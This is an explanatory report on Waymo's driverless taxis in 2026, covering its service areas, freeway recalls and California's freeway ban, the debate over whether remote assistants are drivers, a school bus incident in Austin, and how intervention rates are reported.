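Paoletto counts 15 American cities where Waymo was carrying passengers by November 2026. Aguilar Prieto counts 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The counts may differ because some areas cover more than one city. The areas include the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Phoenix, Denver, Austin, San Antonio, Atlanta, Nashville, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

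Waymo's service areas were growing quickly. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles within a week, about five times the land area of San Francisco, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The fleet was growing too. Waymo does not disclose its exact size (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), but recalls give a good idea of it. They covered 3,791 vehicles in May and 4,488 in November.

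The domain includes some airports, among them San Antonio International since October. The taxis run at night and in ordinary rain. Snow is harder, and the taxis in Denver, the snowiest of these cities, began taking riders only in September, so their first winter of public service had barely started by December.

Waymo's domain included freeways in only five areas (the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), and the company has offered no driverless freeway rides anywhere since mid-November. Its service on surface streets continues as normal. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so Waymo has gone back to using safety drivers on those roads.

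### Floods, roadworks and police officers

Four recalls in 2026 concerned what Waymo's cars did when the road ahead was flooded or closed, or when a police officer was directing traffic. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can carry out these recalls by changing their software or limits itself, without sending them to a garage.

| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles | What went wrong | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|---|
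| Flooded roads (May) | 3,791 | On faster roads, cars might slow down for deep water but not stop | Excluded risky roads and weather while it developed a final remedy |
| Freeway construction zones (June) | 3,871 | Cars drove into construction zones at speed | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software |
| Closed freeway lanes (November) | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | Took the cars off freeways; no final remedy by the end of November |
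| Manual traffic control (November) | 4,488 | A car had a collision after an officer directing it was briefly obstructed | Completed an update on 6 November |

On 20 April, the empty Waymo detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept going when it should simply have stopped.

On 11 and 19 April, Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Road authorities had planned these closures, so better information about roadworks might have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said the system might have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards,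 or might have failed to recognise the construction zone. A passenger quoted in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) described feeling "utterly helpless" as the car went through the cones and away from the police.

Waymo halted freeway driving again and wrote new software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when the car might be in one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, though Bay Area passengers had to wait until about the end of July.

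The fix wasn't enough. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

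On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. The ban will stay until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter reports that the DMV has set no timetable and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

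Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 were largely isolated and had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in the other states, where the DMV has no authority. It filed the two recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to "unusual circumstances".

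The lack of injuries is not very reassuring, because a single mistake by a car moving at speed among road workers could hurt someone. It is also hard to accept that the incidents were isolated. Waymo's filing describes 13 in April and May, and 11 more followed in the autumn, after an update designed to prevent them. Nobody outside the company can calculate whether the rate fell without knowing how many miles the cars drove on freeways. Still, the return of the same fault suggests that Waymo hadn't understood it well enough when it put the cars back.

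Driving into a closed lane is a failure even if the lane is outside the car's domain. A domain can exclude construction zones, and SAE International describes a freeway feature whose domain does, but a Level 4 system has to enforce its own limits. These cars either drove badly inside their domain or failed to notice that they had left it. Both are failures of monitoring and responding, which are the core of the driving task.

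The freeway ban would also remain if we imagined that Waymo had a depot and customers there. It is a permit condition, but the DMV imposed it because of how the cars drove, and Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin without any order from California. At least for now, the freeway limit reflects something the cars can't do, though the boundary around San Diego may not.

Limiting where a car drives can't prevent some failures. Claims Journal reports that in November NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymos that had passed stopped school buses, most of them after the company said it had deployed a software fix. A company can keep its cars off freeways and away from flooded underpasses, but any useful city taxi service will encounter school buses. A geofence narrows the range of problems a car has to solve, but the car still has to handle ordinary driving.

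### What would be broad enough?

A car that can drive itself only on a closed track does too little to count as fully self-driving, but most people don't need one that can drive everywhere in the world. Land area is a poor way to measure what lies between, because it doesn't reflect how many people live there. The 250 square miles that Waymo added in October are less than 0.01% of the land in the United States, but far more people live there than in the same area of Nevada desert.

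A share of the population is more informative, and we can estimate it roughly for the 12 places listed above. The 2020 census counted about 13 million people within the limits of their main cities, with San Francisco standing for the Bay Area, or 4% of the country's 331 million. Their entire metropolitan areas, including San Jose's, had about 56 million people, or 17%. The share who live in a service area is probably between these figures, because Waymo's areas extend into some suburbs but don't cover whole metropolitan regions. Waymo's remaining cities would add a little, but most Americans still can't take a Waymo from home.

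Population is a flawed measure of a service area because it doesn't account for where people want to go. The population covered also didn't change when Waymo stopped driving on freeways, though many trips became slower.

Counting road miles has the opposite problem, because it treats every road alike, however much people use it. Interstate highways make up only about 1% of the length of America's public roads but carry about a quarter of the miles people drive. A car that couldn't use any interstate could therefore still satisfy the forecasting question that asks for Level 4 on over 90% of public roads.

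The share of trips that a car could complete seems the best of these measures, because a trip counts only if the start, the destination and a reasonable route between them are all inside the domain. It is also closest to SAE International's reason for reserving "full" for Level 5, which is that the car should meet the needs of somebody who can't drive. Suppose a person in San Diego makes 20 trips a week, 18 of them within the service area. The population measure counts this person as covered, while the trip measure gives 90%, because the other two trips still require a bus, a friend or their own car. If 17% of Americans were in the same position and nobody else had any service, Waymo could complete about 15% of the country's trips, assuming everyone travels equally often.

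The national figure matters to an investor or a transport planner, but the figure for one person is more relevant to whether a car has replaced the driver in that person's life. Individual figures vary a great deal. A retired person who seldom leaves the city might already be close to 100%, while a plumber with customers all over the county might not reach half. A reasonable standard for "broad enough" would be that most residents of a region could stop driving and still get to the places they regularly go. A service area can fall short of that standard even if its boundaries stay the same. A Phoenix commuter who took the freeway to work by Waymo in October had to go by surface streets in late November, or find someone else to drive.

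## What do remote assistants do, and is it driving?

Waymo says the remote assistants who advise its cars don't drive them. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that in practice they often do. If so, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel sometimes has a human driver.

The dispute reached the US Senate in February 2026, when Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, revealed at a commerce committee hearing that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines. That week, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask what their remote staff do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, compares the answers. The companies were describing their own operations, and all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in, but the answers give a good idea of the work.

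The companies disagree about what the job resembles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens the staff who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who help human truckers. In Waymo's letter, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations and a former Navy pilot, rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. An aircraft dispatcher follows a whole flight, whereas a Waymo assistant handles one question, usually in a few seconds, and then takes the next from another car.

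### From question to answer

The car starts the request. In an example from Motional's letter, a taxi enters a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. It stops safely and sends a request that describes the scene and includes its own plan.

The request goes to an available assistant, who at Waymo must also have passed a test for that type of request. Assistants see the scene through the car's cameras and other sensors. Zoox's assistants can also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see the car's next planned action. Motional's assistants cannot see inside the cabin.

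The person then approves the car's plan or proposes another. In the pick-up area, they might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past the congestion instead of waiting for it to clear. Waymo's assistants may also handle requests unrelated to routes, such as checking whether a car is empty or needs cleaning, or answering a question about something on the road.

The system keeps control of the car while it waits for a remote assistant's answer. McNamara writes that Waymo's cars resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before an assistant replies, and that they are designed to request more context even when they could confidently proceed without it.

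If a remote assistant suggests a path, the system checks it against current sensor data. In a Waymo video, an assistant suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride through. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the assistant suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so. If advice can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is, and the company may send someone to it.

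Waymo gives its most complex cases to an Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to the police and passengers, and arrange towing.

The kinds of help that cars need can change quickly. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, about 6% did. Motional attributes the drop to its cars getting better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. These percentages don't show whether the cars needed help less often overall.

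### Where J3016 draws the line

SAE International limits remote assistance to information or advice that helps a car continue its trip. Remote driving means performing "part or all" of the driving task, or of the fallback, in real time from a distance. A remote driver also has the authority to overrule the system's steering and speed.

J3016 includes two examples of assistance. In one, a Level 4 car comes to unannounced roadworks and reports that it can't get past. A person gives it a new path around them, and the car drives that path by itself. In the other, a car stops for an object that seems too big to drive over. A person looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

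A remote driver can be close to the car and have no steering wheel. In another of SAE International's examples, somebody gets out of a car near a parking space and holds down a button on the key while a Level 2 feature parks the car. If a dog runs into the car's path, the person lets go of the button and the car stops. This person is a remote driver, even though the car does all the steering, because the feature relies on them to notice the dog.

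The person with the key and the assistant who identifies the bag both judge what is in front of the car. But the person with the key has to keep watching and act without being asked, while the assistant answers a question about something the car has already detected and stopped for. If a dog ran out while the assistant was looking at the bag, the car would have to detect it.

Occasional remote driving is also compatible with Level 4. SAE International describes a delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus and parks itself by the road, after which a remote driver returns it to its yard. The vehicle has already performed its own fallback by parking, so the remote driver is only recovering it. Human roles can change during a trip, and a company with a remote-driving tool hasn't necessarily built a Level 3 system.

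### What seven companies allow

The table summarises the companies' letters. Some of the delay figures come from later correspondence with Markey's office. They are one-way and don't include the time a person takes to answer.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | No | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
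| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve the car's own | No | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths, direct a car to stop | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given | Texas, California |
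| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | No | At worst 333 | United States |

Tesla is the clear exception. According to its letter, staff may take direct control of a car in rare cases when everything else has failed. The car must be stopped or nearly stopped when they take over, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla wants to be able to quickly move a car that has stopped in a bad place without waiting for emergency services or its own field staff. This is remote driving by any definition, though its purpose is much like that of recovering the delivery vehicle on the campus.

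Tesla's staff can also send a car a "nudge", which moves it a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. This is harder to classify. It is remote driving if only the person checks that the way is clear, but advice if the system checks and can refuse.

Waymo's tool for getting a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road raises the same problem. With it, a member of the Event Response Team could prompt the car to move at 2 mph at fixed steering angles. McNamara calls the tool an additional safeguard and writes that Waymo had never used it outside training. He also says the company has never used remote driving. That may be true, but if the person using the tool had to watch for other traffic, they would be a remote driver, like the person with the car key.

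Both companies say their remote assistants rarely control the cars directly. The dispute about Waymo is mainly over ordinary requests, in which the assistant cannot steer or brake.

### Do delay and distance matter?

Waymo's signals take about 100 milliseconds longer each way to the Philippines than to its American centres. Waymo compares the connection's speed to the blink of an eye, but Markey's office replies that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer than the domestic one. The office also cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, though it acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

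A signal delay that is dangerous for someone steering a car remotely may be harmless for someone giving it advice. A car at 25 mph travels less than four feet in 100 milliseconds. If the assistant needs five seconds to look at the scene and answer, the car could travel about 180 feet, and a pedestrian could step into the road. The scene is likely to change much more while the assistant thinks than while the signal travels, so the car's last check before it moves is a more important safeguard than a faster connection.

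Delay matters more for Tesla, because its remote staff are allowed to drive. At 10 mph, a 300-millisecond delay means the car travels more than four feet before the person sees what its cameras recorded. Tesla's software checks connection quality before it accepts commands, but the company didn't give Markey a figure.

The other objection to overseas staff is that they may not know American road rules. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, where they must have a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and good English. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, since the rules differ. This seems a reasonable worry, because an excellent driver from another country may not know when cars in Texas have to stop for a school bus.

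Waymo stresses that its overseas staff never drive the cars, but it trains them in American road rules. It would have little reason to do so if their knowledge of the rules didn't affect how the cars behaved. Motional instead uses staff with American licences, except for a few people who can't get one because of a physical disability. This policy makes sense if the work requires a driver's judgement but not the physical ability to drive.

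### The case that assistants are driving

J3016 counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, which is the best starting point for Koopman's argument. A person who tells a car whether a light is red has recognised something for the car, and the car acts on the answer. That person seems to have done part of the driving task, and J3016 defines a driver as somebody who performs part or all of it in real time.

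According to Koopman, a remote assistant in San Francisco told a Waymo that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction in front of a vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman points out that people would normally call whoever decided to run the red light the driver, and asks what the assistant was doing if not driving.

Waymo testified in the Senate hearing that the car is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replied that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. When Waymo described an assistant's information as "just one additional input", he answered that an accelerator pedal is also one computer input among many. He complained that Waymo had never plainly denied that its assistants are drivers.

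Two weeks later, the company came closer to a denial when McNamara wrote to Markey that the assistants don't "directly control, steer, or drive" the cars, and that Waymo has never used remote driving "where a human performs the Dynamic Driving Task". The second statement leaves out the words "part or all" from J3016's definition of remote driving, and Koopman accuses the assistants of doing part of the task.

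Koopman also suggested that a Waymo might drop to Level 2 for "a few tens of seconds" while it gets help, then return to Level 4. J3016 does allow a vehicle's level to change during a trip, but a Waymo assistant doesn't supervise the car constantly, as a Level 2 driver must. The car still brakes for a cyclist without help, and the assistant has no brake to press. If the car were at Level 2 during those seconds, nobody would be doing the driver's job. Also, a system's design determines its level, and Waymo didn't design this one to have a supervisor.

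The trouble is that J3016 has no level at which a person does a little of the recognition and nothing else. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, offers a better way to describe such a person. He abandons the choice between "driver" and "assistant" and lists six roles, each of which somebody can have on site or remotely:

- An operator continuously controls at least one aspect of the vehicle, such as its steering.
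- A supervisor watches the automation and intervenes without being asked.
- A decider makes or approves a decision when the automation requests it.
- A responder deals with incidents that the automation isn't equipped to handle.
- People on standby wait until one of the other roles is needed.
- A maintainer repairs, charges and cleans the vehicle.

An assistant who says what colour a light is would be a decider. One who has to work out what the car should do next, instead of choosing between options, is a responder. Supervisors and deciders differ in who has to notice the problem. The person with the car key is a supervisor on this list, and the person who identifies the empty bag is a decider.

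These roles are deliberately independent of the SAE levels, because Koopman wants states and cities to be able to regulate the people in each role whatever level a company claims. He also argues that deciders have a duty to take care, because there would be no point in asking them a question unless their answer could change what the car does, and therefore affect safety.

This position is stronger than the claim that all robotaxis have remote drivers. It explains why a remote assistant's careless answer can hurt somebody, but it doesn't require us to call the assistant a driver when they can't steer, brake or see the car for more than a few seconds.

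In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman recommends *What self-driving companies should learn from drone remote operations*, a March 2026 paper by Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot. The crew of a large military drone may direct it by setting points on a map while its computers fly it, and people still call the person in charge its pilot. By that standard, someone who gives a taxi a new path might count as a driver. However, the drone's crew monitors and is responsible for the whole flight, so its members are more like Koopman's supervisors than like Waymo's assistants.

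### The case that they aren't

The companies can also cite J3016, which supports their position. The person who identifies the empty bag is classifying an object, which SAE International gives as an example of assistance. It adds that the system performs the complete driving task even when a person assists it, so SAE clearly considered this kind of help and decided not to call it driving.

When the car stops for the bag, it has already detected the object and responded safely, and it can wait as long as necessary. It needs the remote assistant's answer to continue the trip, not to avoid a crash. McNamara similarly writes that requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". Aurora's trucks must also be able to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

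A driver who asks a passenger to check a blind spot is still the driver. A driver who had to ask someone else whether the light ahead was red would also still be the driver, but would fail a driving test, because drivers are expected to see that for themselves. So a remote assistant's help with ordinary perception may be better evidence about the system's competence than about who is driving.

Industry guidance also supports the companies' position. In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of self-driving companies within an SAE programme, published a best practice for remote assistance. Aurora says it led this work and follows the result. Under the best practice, as Koopman quotes it, remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the driving task).

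Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audit its programme against this best practice in 2025. According to McNamara, the auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres, observed training and daily work, and considered whether the staff were assisting or driving. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices met the best practice.

The audit is useful evidence that the assistants do what Waymo says they do, and it would presumably have revealed any staff who were steering the cars remotely. It can't settle the argument with Koopman, who accepts that Waymo's staff don't steer but disagrees with the standard the auditors applied. A company can follow the AVSC's definition while its assistants affect safety in ways the definition overlooks.

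The companies also argue that a car can reject bad advice. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Zoox says its taxis wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". This is plausible for a suggested path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist whom the assistant missed, and the car can wait.

A factual answer is much harder to check. If the system asks whether a light is red because it can't tell, it has no reliable reading of its own to compare with the answer. It might still check the answer against other evidence, such as whether traffic is crossing in front of it. It might also have asked only to confirm a likely answer, as Waymo says its cars sometimes do. But as the system becomes less certain, it needs the answer more and is less able to reject a wrong one.

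### The school bus in Austin

A case in Austin, Texas, shows what can happen when a car accepts a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, described it in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the source of the account below.

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central barrier, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way, in daylight and good weather, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

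Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus, on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it, and nobody crashed.

The system was right to stop, although all five human drivers who passed the bus broke the law. It then sent a sensible question to a human remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. If the assistant had said "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

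This is hard to reconcile with the view that assistants have no part in safety. Children were boarding the bus, and the law is meant to protect any who cross the road. The AVSC's statement that remote assistance can't perform safety-critical functions is misleading as a description of what happened in Novi, though it may be true as a definition. Koopman's "decider" fits the assistant well, because the car sent the assistant one decision to make and the car's behaviour depended on the answer.

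The case doesn't show that the assistant was a driver in J3016's sense, though. The system steered and watched for other traffic, and nobody in Michigan could have braked if a child had run out. The question about the bus is very similar to the one about the bag, since in both a car has stopped for something and a person tells it, in effect, that it can go. The NTSB calls the exchange remote assistance and takes its definition from J3016, although it was describing the event and not ruling on Koopman's argument.

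Markey's office uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is a fair criticism of Waymo, whose car stopped for the right reason and then accepted a remote assistant's answer that contradicted that reason. The NTSB hasn't established how confident the system was that it had seen a school bus. If it was fairly confident, it gave too much weight to the assistant's one-word answer, but if it was very unsure, it had no way to detect that the answer was wrong.

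In either case, Waymo chose what the car could do after a "No". It could have designed the system to require a second assistant's answer before the car passed anything that might be a school bus, or to keep the car stopped until the vehicle moved away. Either design would have caused some delay to traffic behind the car. So the mistake was partly Waymo's, even though the assistant's decision set the car in motion.

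Markey's office also asks whether the assistant lacked an American licence or saw an out-of-date picture. Distance probably doesn't explain the answer, since the assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's connections are as fast as anywhere. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't explain it either, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the question or been careless. Bringing all of Waymo's assistants to the United States wouldn't prevent mistakes like these.

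We can't assume that human error caused every school bus case. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo drove around a bus and past its stop arm, close to children getting off. In December, Waymo recalled its cars to update their software. By then, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The January case came after the update, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo passed another Austin bus on 25 March while children were boarding.

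NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into whether that update was adequate covers 2,895 vehicles. The defect is that a Waymo may pass a school bus "after initially slowing or stopping", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The car on East Oltorf Street did this, but a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer before it passed the bus. An update that improved how well the cars recognise buses might not prevent a repeat unless it also changed when they ask for help or what they do with the reply.

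The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed the case as ongoing in April 2026, and the findings were still preliminary in September. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, or until 2027 or early 2028. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without anyone issuing a ticket.

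## How often do people step in, and could the cars manage without them?

A remote assistant's one-word answer sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin. In the letters that opened the Senate inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and how often a person's input changes what the vehicle was going to do. None of them gave a figure, so it is hard to tell how much the cars depend on this help.

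Their reasons vary. May Mobility told Markey that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that companies have no standard way of measuring it, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro said that such details could create security weaknesses or reveal confidential information. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies" for Aurora's trucks. Tesla left the question out of its reply and said that some answers would expose trade secrets.

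Waymo tracks its requests by city and time of day to schedule enough staff, and it says the rate per mile has fallen. In Waymo's letter, McNamara argues that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of the driving system, and that publishing the data would give competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress". Both claims are hard to believe together, because if competitors could learn about Waymo's engineering progress from the data, it must be relevant to the system's performance.

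His better argument is that the number of requests overstates how often the cars need help, since the system resolves most requests before anyone replies and sends some only as a precaution. So a car might send many requests, receive few answers and need even fewer. Markey's office contends that frequent help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. It would if the cars couldn't manage without that help, but a high rate of requests wouldn't prove that they couldn't. The companies could settle the matter by publishing how often their cars request help and how often they need it.

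### What Waymo's staffing allows

Waymo has published enough to work out an upper limit on how much help its cars get from people. In February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. Its fleet of about 3,000 cars was providing over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week.

- Seventy people on duty for all 168 hours of a week make 11,760 hours, or about 42 million seconds.
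- Divided by 400,000 trips, that is at most about 106 seconds of an assistant's time per trip.
- Divided by four million miles, it is at most about 11 seconds per mile.

The real figures must be lower, because this calculation assumes that every assistant is busy every second. They also spend time waiting for requests, checking whether cars are clean and arranging tow trucks.

With one assistant for every 43 cars, Waymo couldn't have had someone in an office secretly driving each car, or even people watching all of them closely. But the ceiling of 11 seconds of assistant time per mile still leaves room for a lot of help. Assistants could give about one answer per mile, or ten per trip, if each took ten seconds, and one every three miles if each took 30 seconds. The true rate could also be a hundredth of that, since the staffing figures would look the same if the company kept plenty of people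 in reserve.

The time an assistant spends on a decision is also a poor measure of its importance. An assistant could spend a minute deciding whether a seat needs cleaning but only a few seconds deciding whether a school bus is loading children.

Waymo has grown since February. Rivers reports that its November recalls covered 4,488 cars, and Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer count of assistants. If only 70 were still on duty in November, each would have had about 64 cars, but the company may well have hired more. Hubbard also finds that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. The 106 seconds per trip therefore covers the drive to the pick-up as well as the ride.

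Cruise was more forthcoming, but only after California took away its driverless permit in 2023. That November, Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. The New York Times had reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for every car, but most of them weren't remote assistants. Cruise said it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

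To compare Waymo's ceiling of 11 seconds per mile with Cruise's percentage, we have to guess how fast a Waymo travels. At an average of 15 mph, a mile takes four minutes, so 11 seconds is between 4% and 5% of the driving time. Only about 1,600 of the 3,000 cars would then have been driving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant, which isn't far from Cruise's ratio. We therefore can't conclude from the staffing figures that Waymo's cars needed less help in 2026 than Cruise's did in 2023. The figures are consistent with Brooks's assumption that people step in a few percent of the time, but equally consistent with a much lower share.

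### What disengagement reports measured

For years, California's disengagement reports were the closest thing to a public record of how often people stepped in. From 2014, companies testing automated cars in the state had to report their annual test mileage and each time a safety driver took control because the technology had failed or seemed unsafe. The last reports under this system covered more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

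People often used the reports to rank companies, although the California DMV says it didn't design them for that. In 2019, Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or about one every 13,000 miles, and Cruise reported 0.082, or about one every 12,000. Both companies dismissed the measure, according to *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, an unofficial copy of a Verge article. Waymo said the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology.

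They had a point, though it also served their interests. Driving a mile in central San Francisco is harder than driving one in Palo Alto, and motorway driving is different again. Companies also decided what to count. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, another unofficial copy of a Verge article, describes a Cruise car that ran a red light after its safety driver took control to avoid blocking a crosswalk. Cruise left the incident out because, in its view, the driver hadn't acted out of concern for safety and the system hadn't failed. The measure also discouraged caution, because a company that told its safety drivers to intervene at the first doubt would look worse than one that told them to wait and see.

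The reports also left out most of what a passenger would want to know. Companies didn't have to report disengagements during testing in other states or during service under a deployment permit, which Waymo needs to run its driverless taxis commercially. Remote advice wouldn't have counted as a disengagement anyway, since the driving system stays engaged while a human assistant advises it.

Markey's office raised a discrepancy in its letter to Waymo. In 2021, Reuters quoted an anonymous former Waymo remote operator who said he had to "disengage" the system and intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. If both numbers measured the same thing, this one operator would have exceeded the company's 2020 total in a single day. Markey's office calls the explanation for the discrepancy "unclear" and suggests that Waymo's data may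 be inaccurate.

The operator and Waymo were almost certainly counting different things. He may have been using "disengage" loosely for any request he answered, and California's definition excludes those requests. The cars he helped may have been in Arizona, where Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and he may not have been describing 2020. He is also a single unnamed witness, and Markey's office was relying on a news report of what he said. The discrepancy is weak evidence that Waymo hid anything, but much better evidence that a company could report one disengagement every 29,000 miles while its remote staff were busy all day.

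California abolished disengagement reports in rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report miles driven, system failures, hard braking during testing, and "vehicle immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves or drives it. For each immobilization, the company must state how long the car was stopped, what it tried before a person moved the car, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks.

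This is an improvement, because immobilizations in paid driverless service now count. But the definition still excludes a car that waits for advice and then drives on. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has a separate measure that includes such cars. Since a 2024 decision, taxi companies have had to report "stoppage events", which are stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help.

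| Measure | Does it cover paid driverless service? | Does it count a car that drives on after remote advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement (DMV, until 2026) | No | No |
| Vehicle immobilization (DMV, from 2026) | Yes | No |
| Stoppage event (CPUC) | Yes | Only if the stop lasts two minutes or more |

None of these measures would count a question that an assistant answers within seconds, no matter how important the answer is. The number of stoppage events comes closest to measuring how much the cars rely on people. Waymo has published that number for one day, but claims confidentiality for the stoppage events in its quarterly reports.

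### The day San Francisco lost power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, the system sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

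Waymo says there were no notable problems in the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., requests to the assistants rose well above normal, replies took longer, and some cars sat at dark junctions while traffic built up around them. At 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

A small shortage of staff can cause a long queue. Suppose that assistants can answer 100 requests a minute but 110 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait three minutes. Normally the requests come from different cities at different times and are about different problems, so a modest team can handle them. When a power cut turns off the traffic lights, hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at once. Human taxi drivers would face the same unlit signals, but each would decide when to go without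 joining a queue.

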